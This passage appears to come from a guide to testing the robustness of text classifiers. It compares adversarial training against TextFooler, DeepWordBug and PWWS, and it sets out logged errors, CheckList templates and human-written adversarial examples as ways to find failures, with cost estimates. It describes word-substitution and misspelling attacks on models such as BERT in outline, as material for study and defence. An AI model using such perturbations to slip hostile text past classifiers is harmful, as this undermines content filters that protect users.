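| Film reviews, TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, ordinary | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Offensive tweets, DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
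| AG's News, ordinary | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| AG's News, DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings gave some protection against word replacement, but always less than training on TextFooler's output. Training for up to 20 passes didn't close the gap. Training on TextFooler's output also protected against PWWS, so the two word-replacement attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses.

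"Realistic" in the title refers to the synonym attacks, which are supposed to keep a text's meaning and grammar. It doesn't mean ordinary text, and readers in Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy's later survey usually found TextFooler's texts suspicious. Only the ordinary column bears on natural errors. Accuracy there rose by at most 0.3 points and in two cases fell by more than three, although the paper calls the effect negligible.

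Training on attack-made errors may help a model even if its score on ordinary text doesn't change. If only 2% of test reviews contain a misspelling that matters, and the model gets half of those reviews wrong, fixing all of these errors would raise its accuracy by only one percentage point. Karpukhin and colleagues' translation system did slightly worse on clean German text, but its score on text full of collected misspellings nearly doubled. A developer therefore has to test on ordinary texts that contain the problem the training was meant to fix to see whether the training helped.

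Training on collected examples seems to carry over better. Le and colleagues trained BERT on spellings from one set of comments and attacked it with spellings from another. The ANTHRO attack's success rate fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments, and from 82% to 30% on hate speech.

There is less evidence for current models. Hu and colleagues tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to handle questions reworded as casual speech. Strong training raised its accuracy on them from 57.2% to 58.3% but lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 60.9% to 58.0%. Gentler training didn't lower accuracy on the original questions, but it didn't help with the reworded ones either. The experiment didn't include typos or synonyms, so it is only weak evidence that training a model to handle those can lower its accuracy on ordinary text.

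### Other places to find failures

An attack is one of several ways to collect errors, and the others have different blind spots.

**Logged errors** come from texts that users sent. They are the only source that shows how often each problem occurs. But the model got most logged texts right, so finding the errors takes a lot of labelling. Relying on complaints takes less work, but misses every error that users don't notice. Logs also raise privacy problems and contain nothing from people who haven't used the system yet.

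**Templates** test one skill at a time. The best-known example is CheckList, a toolkit that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. A tester might write "I don't think the [noun] is [adjective]" and fill the gaps with 20 nouns and 20 approving adjectives. This gives 400 sentences labeled negative that test how a model handles negation, which TextFooler does not test. But the sentences are stiff, the tester has to think of the skill first, and 400 failures on one template count as only one finding.

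**Human-written adversarial questions** are meant to fool a model, and they can use reasoning, sarcasm or knowledge of the world in ways that word swaps can't. In AdvGLUE, human-written entailment examples were much harder than those made by TextFooler or TextBugger. But these questions depend on which model the writers had to fool, and they don't show how common a problem is.

We can roughly compare the costs by assuming three labels per text at six cents each, the rate Morris and colleagues paid per rating in 2020, and ignoring fees.

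| Source | Assumption | Cost per usable error |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | People check the seed text and the altered text, and 93% pass | About $0.40 |
| Logged texts | The model gets 5% wrong | About $3.60 |
| People replacing words | Pay in Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues' study, before checking | About $11 |
| Templates | The template supplies the label | Almost nothing after the writing |

The $11 is the $533 paid to the 43 workers divided by about 48 valid examples. That pay also covered their practice tasks, and the last four reviews alone took the average worker 111 minutes. Free writing would probably cost less per error, because it fooled the model more often. For logged texts, the cost per error depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy. If the model gets only 1% wrong, each error costs $18.

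### Combining them

A random sample of logged texts is a sensible starting point because it shows the overall error rate and the most common causes. The tester can then write templates for each cause that looks like a missing skill, and use the logged texts that the model got right as seed texts for an attack. If typing errors matter, misspellings from a collected list are better than random letters. Paid writers cost the most, so they should focus on subjects or skills that the other methods have left out. Each source needs its own score, just as each attack does.

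Testers can also use the logs to check an attack's findings. Suppose a classifier's errors under DeepWordBug suggest that it fails when an opinion word is misspelt. The tester finds 200 logged reviews that contain a misspelt opinion word and 200 of similar length and subject that don't. People label all 400. If the model gets 14% of the first group wrong and 6% of the second, the difference is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about six, so the weakness probably exists in ordinary use too.

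The same sample shows how much the weakness raises the overall error rate. If 2% of all reviews contain such a misspelling, the increase is about 0.16 percentage points, or 16 extra mistakes in 10,000 reviews. If the two groups had failed equally often, the tester would have no evidence that the weakness affects ordinary users, although a spammer could still exploit it.
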